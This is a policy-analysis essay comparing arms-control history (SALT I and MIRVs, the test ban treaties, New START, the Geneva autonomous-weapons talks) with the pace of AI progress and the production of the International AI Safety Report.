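SALT I is the best-documented case of a weapon changing while negotiators discussed it. Until the late 1960s, a long-range missile could strike only one target. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let a single missile strike several. The warheads ride on a small stage that changes course between releases, so that each one falls towards a different target. MIRVs multiplied American firepower cheaply and offered a way to overwhelm the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system of interceptor rockets that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

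MIRVs made striking first more tempting. When every missile has a single warhead, an attacker uses at least one missile for each missile it destroys in its silo. With ten warheads per missile, 100 missiles can aim two warheads at each of 500 silos. If those silos also hold ten-warhead missiles, the attacker uses 1,000 warheads and may destroy 5,000.

Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, reconstructs the American side from declassified records. Most of the dates in the next table are his. He puts the first American deployment in 1971 or 1972, but by June 1970 the Air Force had begun installing Minuteman III missiles, each with three warheads, in silos in North Dakota.

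| Date | Talks | MIRVs |
|---|---|---|
| January 1965 | – | President Johnson authorises the American programme |
| January 1967 | Johnson proposes talks on strategic arms | In development |
| August 1968 | Invasion of Czechoslovakia stops the planned opening | First American flight test, 16 August |
| June 1969 | Nixon administration still preparing its position | Seven Minuteman test flights completed, 21 more planned |
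| November 1969 | Talks open in Helsinki | American testing continues |
| April 1970 | Each side proposes a partial ban in Vienna | American testing nearly finished |
| Summer 1970 | Vienna round continues | Americans finish testing and begin deployment |
| May 1972 | Signature of SALT I | No limit |
| Summer 1973 | Talks on SALT II | First Soviet tests |
| 1974 | Outline of a ceiling agreed at Vladivostok | Soviet deployment begins |

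Thirty-four months passed between Johnson's proposal and the first session, longer than the talks themselves lasted. The IPCC's planning also took longer than the part of its work that people remember. Aleksey Kosygin, the Soviet premier, accepted in principle within five weeks, then avoided the subject when he met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, that summer. The Soviet Union was still behind in missiles, and its leaders wanted to catch up before bargaining. By the summer of 1968 both governments were ready, but Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia four days after the first MIRV test, and Johnson left office before the talks could begin. Clark Clifford, his defence secretary, predicted that a Nixon administration could need a year to get back to the same point, which is how long it took.

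The lost time mattered because outsiders could detect MIRVs only during flight tests, when satellites and radar could follow a missile as it released its warheads. An American intelligence estimate of July 1968 warned that once such missiles were in their silos, nobody could tell them from ordinary ones. Counting their warheads would have required inspectors, whom Moscow refused to admit. A ban that both sides could check therefore had to come before either had tested enough to trust the weapon. For the United States, testing took about two years, and more than half of that time had passed when the Helsinki talks opened.

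### Why SALT I counted launchers

The May 1972 agreement had two parts. A treaty limited each side to two ABM sites, with 100 interceptors at each. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers (silos for land-based missiles and tubes on submarines) but did not limit warheads.

Satellites could count launchers, and the number of Soviet launchers worried Washington. At the end of 1966 the Pentagon had expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles by mid-1968. The Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) describes a memorandum that put the actual number in 1968 at 900 and forecast 1,100 to 1,500 by 1970, compared with 1,054 on the American side. The United States had stopped building silos, so a freeze on them required no change to its plans. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American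 briefing notes from May of that year, states that the country had "no ongoing program but MIRV", which a limit on launchers did not restrict.

According to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, the Soviet launcher ceiling was higher to compensate for America's lead in warheads, MIRV technology and accuracy. This made the deal look balanced when it was signed, but the balance depended on that lead lasting. In June 1972, Kissinger's deputy Alexander Haig estimated the number of warheads on each side in a letter to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. The next table compares his figures with those the two governments declared for September 1990 under START I.

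| | American launchers | American warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I levels, 1972 | 1,710 | about 5,900 | 2,347 | about 3,700 |
| Declared for September 1990 | 1,672 | 8,210 | 2,338 | 9,416 |

The comparison is rough because Haig's figures are estimates of what the permitted forces would carry, while the later figures follow START I's counting rules. But launcher numbers hardly changed in 18 years, while the number of Soviet warheads rose by a factor of about two and a half. American warhead numbers began growing earlier. Before MIRVs, the United States had 1,710 missiles that could each hit one target, and by 1990 it could hit nearly five times as many targets with slightly fewer missiles.

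The SALT I negotiators missed a single change in how missiles worked, and what they had chosen to count stopped being a good measure of the danger. Exponential growth too fast for any institution to match doesn't explain this. A fivefold increase in about twenty years is one doubling roughly every nine years, whereas AI time horizons have doubled in months.

Forecasts of the weapon's progress were also poor, with some too low and others too high. In 1969, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) expected Soviet missiles with up to eight MIRVs by 1978, but deployment began in 1974. Some intelligence projections then had the Soviet Union reaching 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles alone by the mid-1980s, but it declared only 6,612 in 1990.

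### Were the talks too slow, or did nobody want a ban?

The best evidence that delay was to blame comes from the summer of 1968. Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, agreed that serious arms control needed a ban on MIRVs, but they kept quiet about it to avoid provoking the military. Raymond Garthoff, who later served on the SALT delegation, believes they would have proposed a ban if talks had opened that autumn, when American testing had barely begun. This is an informed guess about what they would have done with a few months left in office and the Joint Chiefs of Staff against them. If he is right, the best chance of a ban was lost when the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks.

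Slow negotiations are a weaker explanation for what happened in Nixon's first year, because he could have acted without a treaty. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke urged him to propose an immediate moratorium on MIRV testing. By June, the United States had flown only seven MIRV tests of its Minuteman missile. Kissinger advised against a moratorium, telling Nixon that it would tie his hands. Gerard Smith, who headed ACDA and would lead the delegation, then suggested that neither side add launchers, ABM systems or MIRVs. Nixon forbade him to propose this to the Soviets. At Helsinki the American delegation had orders not to raise MIRVs, and the Soviets did not raise them either.

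Officials who favoured a MIRV ban kept pressing for one. A month before the Vienna talks, Spiers (1970) argued in a secret State Department memorandum, *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, that a MIRV ban with very low ABM levels would best serve American security. In Vienna that April, the White House proposed a ban on testing and deployment, but not production, with on-site inspection. The Soviets countered with a ban on production and deployment, but not testing, without inspectors. Each government exempted the stage it needed. The Americans had nearly finished testing, so a test ban would mostly have bound the Soviets, who had yet to test and wanted to catch up.

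Kieninger shows that Kissinger added the inspection demand to the proposed MIRV ban expecting Moscow to reject it. In private, Nixon had called MIRVs the one issue "we really want to hold the line on". The State Department, ACDA and Kissinger's own scientific advisers all believed American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors, but the Joint Chiefs disagreed. The 1972 briefing notes instead describe American effort and Soviet refusal. They have a point, since checking production would have required inspection.

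Soviet intentions are less clear. The CIA first saw traces of a Soviet MIRV programme in 1969. Smith thought the Soviets might have kept silent at Helsinki because they expected Congress to force the subject onto the agenda. Kieninger works mainly from American records and leaves open whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's freeze. We can be fairly confident that the American president did not want a ban, while the Soviet leadership probably wanted to keep its options open.

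The ABM half of the talks is a useful comparison because the same delegations negotiated it over the same months. When the Americans suggested in April 1970 that each side defend only its capital, the Soviets quickly agreed. By that summer they were offering to conclude a separate ABM agreement before the end of the year. Kissinger refused, fearing that he would lose his means of restraining the Soviet missile build-up. *Nixon and Arms Control* points out that an agreement on defences alone would have let Moscow carry on modernising its missiles, so his fear had some basis. Still, the negotiators could evidently move fast on a subject where both governments wanted a limit. The two sides spent most of the following two years bargaining over what to trade for it.

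The failure of 1969 and 1970 was therefore due more to unwillingness than to slowness, although slowness explains why nobody could repair it. In spring 1973 Kissinger decided that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would be a serious problem, and he proposed that Moscow stop testing them on land-based missiles while the United States kept those it had. Brezhnev flatly rejected this. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". At Vladivostok in November 1974 the two sides accepted MIRVs and agreed only to limit each side to 1,320 launchers carrying them.

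The two explanations also overlap. According to Kieninger, the Joint Chiefs approved Johnson's negotiating position only after the first MIRV test was complete. A tested weapon has more defenders than a planned one, so a government that was open to a ban can stop being open to it during a delay.

### What the case implies for AI

If slow talks were the problem, governments should begin discussing an AI capability before any developer has it and be ready to declare a temporary halt while they negotiate. SALT I took 30 months from opening to signature. In that time, the AI time horizon would grow about 180-fold (7.5 doublings) at the fast rate used earlier, or about 20-fold (4.3 doublings) at the slow rate. Even in the two years when a MIRV test ban was possible, it would double between three and six times.

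If the problem was unwillingness to accept limits, quicker procedures would achieve little. Nixon and Kissinger believed the American technical lead would last. In June 1972 Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. The Soviets began testing them a year later. A government that believes its AI companies are ahead has the same reason to resist limits, and good evidence on how soon rivals catch up might do more to change its mind than faster drafting. Any American talks with China on AI would meet this resistance before they ran short of time.

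An AI agreement would also lack the observable tests that SALT had. A rival's radar can follow a missile test, but a company can train and test a model inside a data centre without anyone outside learning what it can do. Unless developers admit outside evaluators, there may be no stage at which others can verify a ban. Data centres and chips are easier to count, as launchers were, but a limit on chips alone would leave companies free to get more capability out of each one. Smith warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and better training methods could well become such a channel.

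### Why some treaties were quick

The ten days of talks in Moscow in 1963 followed almost five years of failed negotiations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had observed a moratorium on testing from 1958 while they negotiated in Geneva, but they still had no treaty when Kennedy took office in 1961. By then, the Pentagon wanted to resume testing, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The obstacle was inspection, because an underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph and the Western powers wanted to visit suspicious sites. Moscow would allow two or three inspections at most, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, and Washington wanted more.

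On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and proposed a test ban that excluded underground tests. Governments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, so the dispute over inspectors no longer blocked a treaty. Kennedy had already announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. After the Cuban missile crisis both leaders wanted an agreement, and only three delegations had to settle the text.

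Negotiators reached agreement quickly because the treaty did not cover underground tests, the activity that mattered most for new warheads. Testing then moved underground. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, concludes that the treaty helped the superpowers develop their weapons by making underground tests routine. The treaty was still worthwhile because it stopped most of the radioactive fallout, but states did not sign a comprehensive ban for another 33 years.

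New START was quick for a different reason. Its negotiators inherited definitions, data exchanges and inspection practices from START I, which had taken nine years to negotiate. Inspectors from both countries had used those rules since 1994. The talks also had a deadline, because START I was due to expire in December 2009. They missed it by four months, but neither side wanted to lose the inspections for long. The new treaty's main limits, 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, covered weapons that both governments already knew how to count. The 11 months it took to negotiate are therefore a poor guide to how long a first agreement on AI would take.

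Existing verification helps only if both governments want the result, and the INF talks show how much a change of leadership can matter. In November 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused and walked out of the talks two years later. The 1987 treaty nevertheless eliminated these missiles, as Reagan had proposed, along with shorter-range ones. The main difference was Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985 and later accepted both the elimination of the missiles and intrusive inspections.

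Political will is easy to misuse as an explanation, because one can always say after a success that it was there. For the INF Treaty and SALT I, at least, there is evidence apart from the outcome. Reagan's offer stood for six years before Moscow accepted it, and Nixon's officials recorded at the time that he resisted a MIRV ban. Leaders can also hurry a negotiation for political reasons when its content matters little to them. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on the American negotiator Paul Nitze, argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted a SALT agreement before the 1972 election campaign and cared little about the details.

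The length of talks has depended surprisingly little on the number of parties. Negotiations between Washington and Moscow alone took between 11 and 109 months, while several dozen states negotiated the CTBT in 32. But more parties do give more governments the chance to block the result. India refused to accept the CTBT in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote but could not make the 44 states ratify it. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, under way since 2014, operate under a similar consensus rule.

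Seven treaties are too few to separate these influences, especially since the quick cases, the test ban and New START, both had willing leaders, years of earlier work and a ready method of verification. Governments negotiating over AI might follow the test ban's example by starting with an activity they can already observe. They can't yet copy New START, because there is no AI equivalent of START I.

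### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The parties had used its only permitted extension, of five years, in 2021. Verification had failed well before the treaty expired. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the treaty's limits.

President Putin offered to keep to the main limits for a time after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that would include China. Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything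 drastic for six months. By October, Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* said that for the first time since the 1970s there were no treaties limiting the arsenals, no tacit understandings and no talks on new agreements.

In September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that negotiations should have started "yesterday" because they would take a long time in any case (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Russia has an interest in blaming Washington for the gap, but the treaty record supports his claim that talks take a long time. A treaty with China would also have to bind a country that has never accepted limits on its arsenal or the inspections that went with START.

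The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi Jinping left out China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts, which may be a small opening for negotiations. However, the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. As of December 2026, none of the three governments was negotiating limits with another.

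Washington and Moscow still use some Cold War arrangements for avoiding accidents. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests building on them with an agreement among the United States, Russia and China to announce missile launches in advance. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, and China voluntarily gave notice of long-range missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. More ambitiously, all three could observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach soon. They could announce this without years of talks, but they would have to agree on inspections before any of them could be sure that the others were complying.

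## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons since 2014

The longest-running arms talks that deal directly with AI, on weapons that choose their own targets, opened in Geneva in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). By November 2026, 150 months later, the parties had still not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. By comparison, the lengthy START I talks took 109 months.

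The 1980 convention restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian's finding that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is correct if one excludes a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions.

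An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without a person approving the strike. After someone switches it on, it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. The user may therefore not know what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone that a pilot steers by radio is not autonomous. An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source.

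### From discussion to drafting

The parties set the first task of the talks in 2013 and have widened it four times since, always by consensus.

| Decided | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Discuss the weapons at informal meetings | Three meetings, 2014 to 2016 |
| December 2016 | Set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to explore options | First session in November 2017, eleven guiding principles in 2019 |
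| December 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate possible measures | Reports in 2022 and 2023 |
| November 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature | Agreed text, 4 September 2026 |
| November 2026 | Elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal form | Due in 2028 |

The guiding principles of 2019 are short and not binding. They affirm that international humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought, applies to these weapons, and that people remain responsible for using them. The 2023 mandate came from a meeting that was closed because Russia had objected to observers. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* called it "another weak mandate". The mandate was nonetheless the first to call for parts of a legal text.

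Supporters of a treaty have meanwhile used the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In its First Committee, which handles disarmament, 164 states voted for a resolution on these weapons in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026. Support was already near its maximum at the first vote, but the demands have grown. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a ban, and the 2026 resolution called for negotiations. The number of states that said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 by August 2026.

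### Thirty days in three years

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026, presented its results in September to the committee preparing the November conference. In the automatic transcript (the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), he counts 30 days of formal meetings over the three years. The group held these meetings in six sessions.

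Between sessions he consulted delegations informally and circulated new versions of a draft known as the rolling text. The main versions date from November 2024, May 2025, December 2025 and June 2026, or about one every six months. Governments use the time between versions to consult their ministries. At the March 2026 session, one delegation asked for the next draft by early June because of inter-agency work and the summer holidays, according to a UN transcript.

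The text changed much faster in the last week. The meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists new suggestions from the chair on 31 August and a revised report on 3 September. Delegates agreed on the final version during the night of 4 September. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. The deadline produced an agreement, but it contained less than many delegations had expected.

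The United States has since asked for more sessions each year and for subgroups on legal and technical questions. Panama instead proposed meeting for at most five days a year if the group was only going to repeat old discussions. More meeting days would speed up the drafting but do less to resolve the main disagreement, which is whether there should be binding rules at all.

### What the conference decided in November 2026

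Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) came to the Seventh Review Conference with a proposal to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. More than 100 states wanted binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing a Reuters report, says the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Greek news site InfoCom (2026) reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and that delegates argued for hours over a few words on the last night. The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November.

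The expert group was given two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* that the parties would write the text first and then decide whether to make it binding, non-binding or a mixture.

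The Guardian described this as a collapse, while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement". Both descriptions are defensible, because the group is now allowed to draft a whole instrument, which it could not do before, but no government has promised to be bound by the result. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

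Leaving the text's legal form until last makes agreement easier now but probably harder later. Before joining the September consensus, Türkiye said, according to a UN transcript, that the text created no new obligations and that each "must" in it only reflected duties a state already had. If the text is to become a protocol, Türkiye will have to reconsider every "must", and other governments may well do the same.

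A protocol adopted in late 2028 would still need time to enter into force. The parties adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995, and it entered into force 33 months later. At the same pace, the first states would be bound in the summer of 2031, 17 years after the talks began.

### Which clauses depend on the technology

In den Bosch told the committee that the group had written its definition to "withstand the test of time". Drafters usually do this with technology-neutral wording, which sets out a result or a duty without naming a technique. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), contains some neutral clauses and others tied to particular techniques.

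| Provision in the December 2025 draft | How it depends on the technology |
|---|---|
| Responsibility cannot pass to machines | It does not |
| Human judgement and control, as appropriate to the context | The duty is constant, but meeting it takes different measures for one drone than for a swarm |
| No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | The test is constant, but different weapons pass it as models and testing methods change |
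| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon disables itself | Jamming can cut the radio link needed for remote deactivation |
| No significant change to the mission by the system itself, including through real-time machine learning | Names a technique |
| Legal review of modifications that affect targeting | The workload grows with the number of software updates |
| Measures against bias in data sets | Assumes that developers trained the weapon on data |

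The definition is also neutral. It covers any combination of weapon and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. On the last day of talks, the chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of doing", and that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on purpose. The protocol on blinding lasers, by contrast, bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind, which lets a maker claim a different purpose.

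A capability test suits software better than a test of purpose, but an overnight software update can give a drone the ability to choose targets without visibly changing it. Delegates dropped the clause on reviewing modifications, which covered this case. France told the preparatory committee that the agreed text left out legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system changing its own mission. The United States also said the group needed more time to discuss the review of modifications. The final text may therefore stay relevant for longer partly because delegates removed some of the clauses that would have become outdated soonest.

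### What changed in the field

When the talks opened, software that could recognise objects in photographs usually needed a powerful desktop computer. It now runs on chips small enough for a cheap quadcopter. METR's time horizon does not capture this change because it measures software work, whereas a drone has to recognise a vehicle in a poor image, with little power and often no radio contact.

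A UN panel of experts on Libya reported in March 2021 that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link in 2020. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had killed someone on its own. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drones had, on a small scale, found and attacked targets without human help.

Drones in Ukraine more commonly use software that takes over for the last part of a flight, after a pilot has chosen the target. This is mainly because jamming tends to cut the radio link just before impact. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. After Ukraine attacked Russian air bases that June, its security service said that drones that lost their signal had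 used AI to continue along a planned route.

Most of this would fall outside the Geneva definition, because a person picked the target. The chair's explanation treats groups of targets similarly. If the attackers have identified a particular formation, they have chosen the target, whereas a drone sent to search for any tank in an area chooses the target itself. The two drones can be identical apart from a setting, so an outsider examining the wreckage may be unable to tell which kind of attack took place. Anews notes that public information often does not show how far people were involved in a strike.

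### Has the wording kept the talks relevant?

In den Bosch makes the most direct case that the talks have kept pace with the technology, and Italy and the United States largely agree. Italy told the committee that the CCW could respond to technological change and that the definition left room for refinement. The United States praised it as flexible and clear. Some evidence supports them. The 2019 principle that accountability cannot be transferred to machines needed little rewording and reappears almost verbatim in the December 2025 draft, although autonomous attack drones moved from exhibition stands to the front line in those six years.

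But a sentence can last because it forbids very little. Russia wants each state to decide on the forms and methods of human control, and Türkiye's statement rules out any duty of constant, direct control. One army could require an officer to approve every strike, another could have an officer approve a search area for a whole day, and both could claim to comply. Compliance would also be harder to verify than it was under SALT I, because satellites could count the launchers it limited but cannot observe human judgement.

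Neutral wording can still be specific, though. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot predict. A ban on targeting people names no technique and would not need updating when the software improves, but it would rule out weapons that some governments may want. The December draft mainly prohibits what humanitarian law already prohibits. The closest it comes to a ban on targeting people is a recommendation to use the weapons only against military objects. The draft is therefore weak more because of what governments would accept than because its wording is neutral.

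The opposing view is that use in the field has settled the matter before diplomats could, though its best-known advocates hold this only in part. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls the weapons "already a reality". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states were content to keep talking "while these weapons enable atrocities". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). All three want a treaty, so they evidently think one could still make a difference. In den Bosch, who partly shares their worry, warned in March that waiting could let the technology overtake the talks.

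There are good reasons to doubt the stronger claim. Activists themselves told the Associated Press that drones that strike independently have appeared only in select cases so far. Ukraine, which has more reason than almost any country to avoid restrictions, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). States have also banned weapons after using them on a large scale, including poison gas in 1925 and anti-personnel mines in 1997. The fighting has probably settled that armies will own weapons with these capabilities, but the rules on when and against whom they may use them are still open.

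The mine ban also shows that such rules can be made faster. In October 1996, after the CCW failed to agree on a ban, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate one outside it, and they signed a treaty 14 months later. Some observers and former military officials now suggest doing the same for autonomous weapons. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive, and South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also warns against moving the talks out of the convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and five European states bordering Russia decided in 2025 to leave it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could be ready before the expert group reports in 2028, but it would probably not bind the countries that build most of these weapons.

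## How the International AI Safety Report and its interim updates are made

The International AI Safety Report assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. No government has to approve its text or publication date, so its most reluctant participants don't limit its pace as they do in the Geneva talks. The first two editions came out a year apart.

### Two editions and two updates

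The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The British government commissioned it, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the work. His team had an interim report ready for the next summit in Seoul six months later.

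| Publication | Date | Months since the previous one | Evidence cut-off or end of writing | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | – | – | – |
| First edition | 29 January 2025 | about 8 | 5 December 2024 | 55 days |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 8.5 | August 2025 or later | at most 2.5 months |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | 2.3 | end of November 2025 | 65 days |

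Both full editions appeared about two months after the writers stopped adding evidence. If editions come out 12 months apart, the newest evidence is eight months old on average when someone consults the report. The same formula gave 53.5 months for an interval as long as the IPCC's last one.

The publication dates follow the AI summits. The first edition came out shortly before the Paris summit in February 2025, and the second shortly before India's in February 2026. A summit gives the writers a fixed deadline, and a similar deadline helped the IPCC finish its special report on 1.5°C quickly.

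No Key Update seems to have appeared since February 2026. When Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources revised its page *Second key update* (2025) on 1 June 2026, it still described the November 2025 update as the second of two. No date for a third edition seems to have been announced either, though a yearly schedule would put it in early 2027. In December 2026 the second edition was ten months old, and its newest evidence was a year old. The first Key Update had come eight and a half months after the first edition.

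### Who writes it and who decides

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 people on the writing team: the chair, the lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, three chapter leads and 28 others. The organisers' figure of more than 100 experts also includes advisers and government nominees.

Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then combine the drafts and send the whole text to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international bodies. They also send it to 24 senior advisers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to reviewers from 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers consider all the comments and use them "where appropriate". Panel members give only technical feedback,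 and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the final text. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, handle the administration.

This gives one person a great deal of influence. Bengio also speaks publicly about the dangers of AI and runs LawZero, an organisation working on safer AI, so a sceptical minister could suspect that the report favours his views. The choice of contributors is a partial safeguard. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, are well-known critics of predictions that AI will soon transform the world. The report also describes disagreements among experts. In the first edition, for instance, their views on whether people will lose control of AI within several years ranged from implausible to likely. But unlike delegates at an IPCC approval session, none of the contributors can veto a sentence.

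### What the missing approval step saves

The next table compares the second edition with the IPCC's 2021 physical-science report. The figures for the AI report are approximate. They are based on the assumption that drafting began when the planning phase ended in July 2025, although some of it may have started earlier.

| Step | IPCC report, 2021 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
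| Scope and timetable | Governments agree by consensus: 23 months | Chair's team consults and decides: about 6 months |
| Choice of authors, drafting and outside review, up to the cut-off | 41 months | about 4 months |
| Cut-off to publication | 6 months | about 2 months |
| Last word on the summary | Governments, line by line | Chair |
| Total | 70 months | about 12 months |

The last government review and the approval session for the IPCC report together took about two months. If the AI report added both steps and they took as long, its publication lag would double to four months and the average age of its newest evidence would rise from eight months to ten. The two extra months equal half a doubling of the time horizon at the fast doubling time of four months, but they account for only a small part of the difference between 12 months and 70.

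Planning accounts for much more of the difference. Bengio's team didn't need consensus on the outline, and changed it substantially during 2025. The second edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bengio explains in his foreword that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that the United Nations panel can deal with broader concerns.

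The second edition dropped the first edition's section on the gap between the few countries that develop AI and the rest. Under a consensus rule, any government that cared about this or another dropped subject could have delayed the outline. India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in his foreword to the second edition that fair access to computing power and data was essential, but his government had no vote on the contents.

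Some of the AI report's speed comes from covering a much smaller literature than an IPCC report on physical science, rather than from the role of governments. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second edition of the AI report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, about a tenth as many references as the IPCC report.

### News that arrived after the writing ended

The first edition was partly out of date by the time it was published. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and in the eight weeks before publication OpenAI released early test results for o3, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers.

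Bengio responded with a chair's note at the front of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). He wrote that o3 had done significantly better than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On one abstract reasoning test, it had performed at a level that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate.

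The gains seemed to come from letting a model use more computing power on each problem. This is expensive, but Bengio pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown with its R1 model that researchers were already bringing the cost down. He asked readers to remember, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote them. Three of the key findings have a footnote referring to his note.

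As the note shows, an advantage of the procedure is that a chair with final responsibility can add a page within weeks. Under line-by-line approval, delegates would have to agree on any such addition to the summary. But the evidence behind the note was thin. It came from the company that built the model, nobody outside the company could use the model yet, and Bengio acknowledged there was no public information about how the model performed on real work. He also wrote partly in the first person, so the note has less authority than a chapter that dozens of experts have reviewed.

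A chair's note can also cover only news that arrives before publication. If OpenAI had released its results in February 2025, readers would have waited until October for the assessment by Bengio's team.

### The Key Updates

Bengio wrote in his foreword to the first update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025), that updates are needed because AI is "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes sometimes taking only weeks. Bengio and colleagues gave another reason in their article on the update, which is that people get used to new AI capabilities so fast that they lose track of how quickly things are changing. In January 2025, models that reason step by step were a recent development with uncertain implications. By October, millions of people used them every day without remarking on it. An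 update that compares the two dates helps people notice the change.

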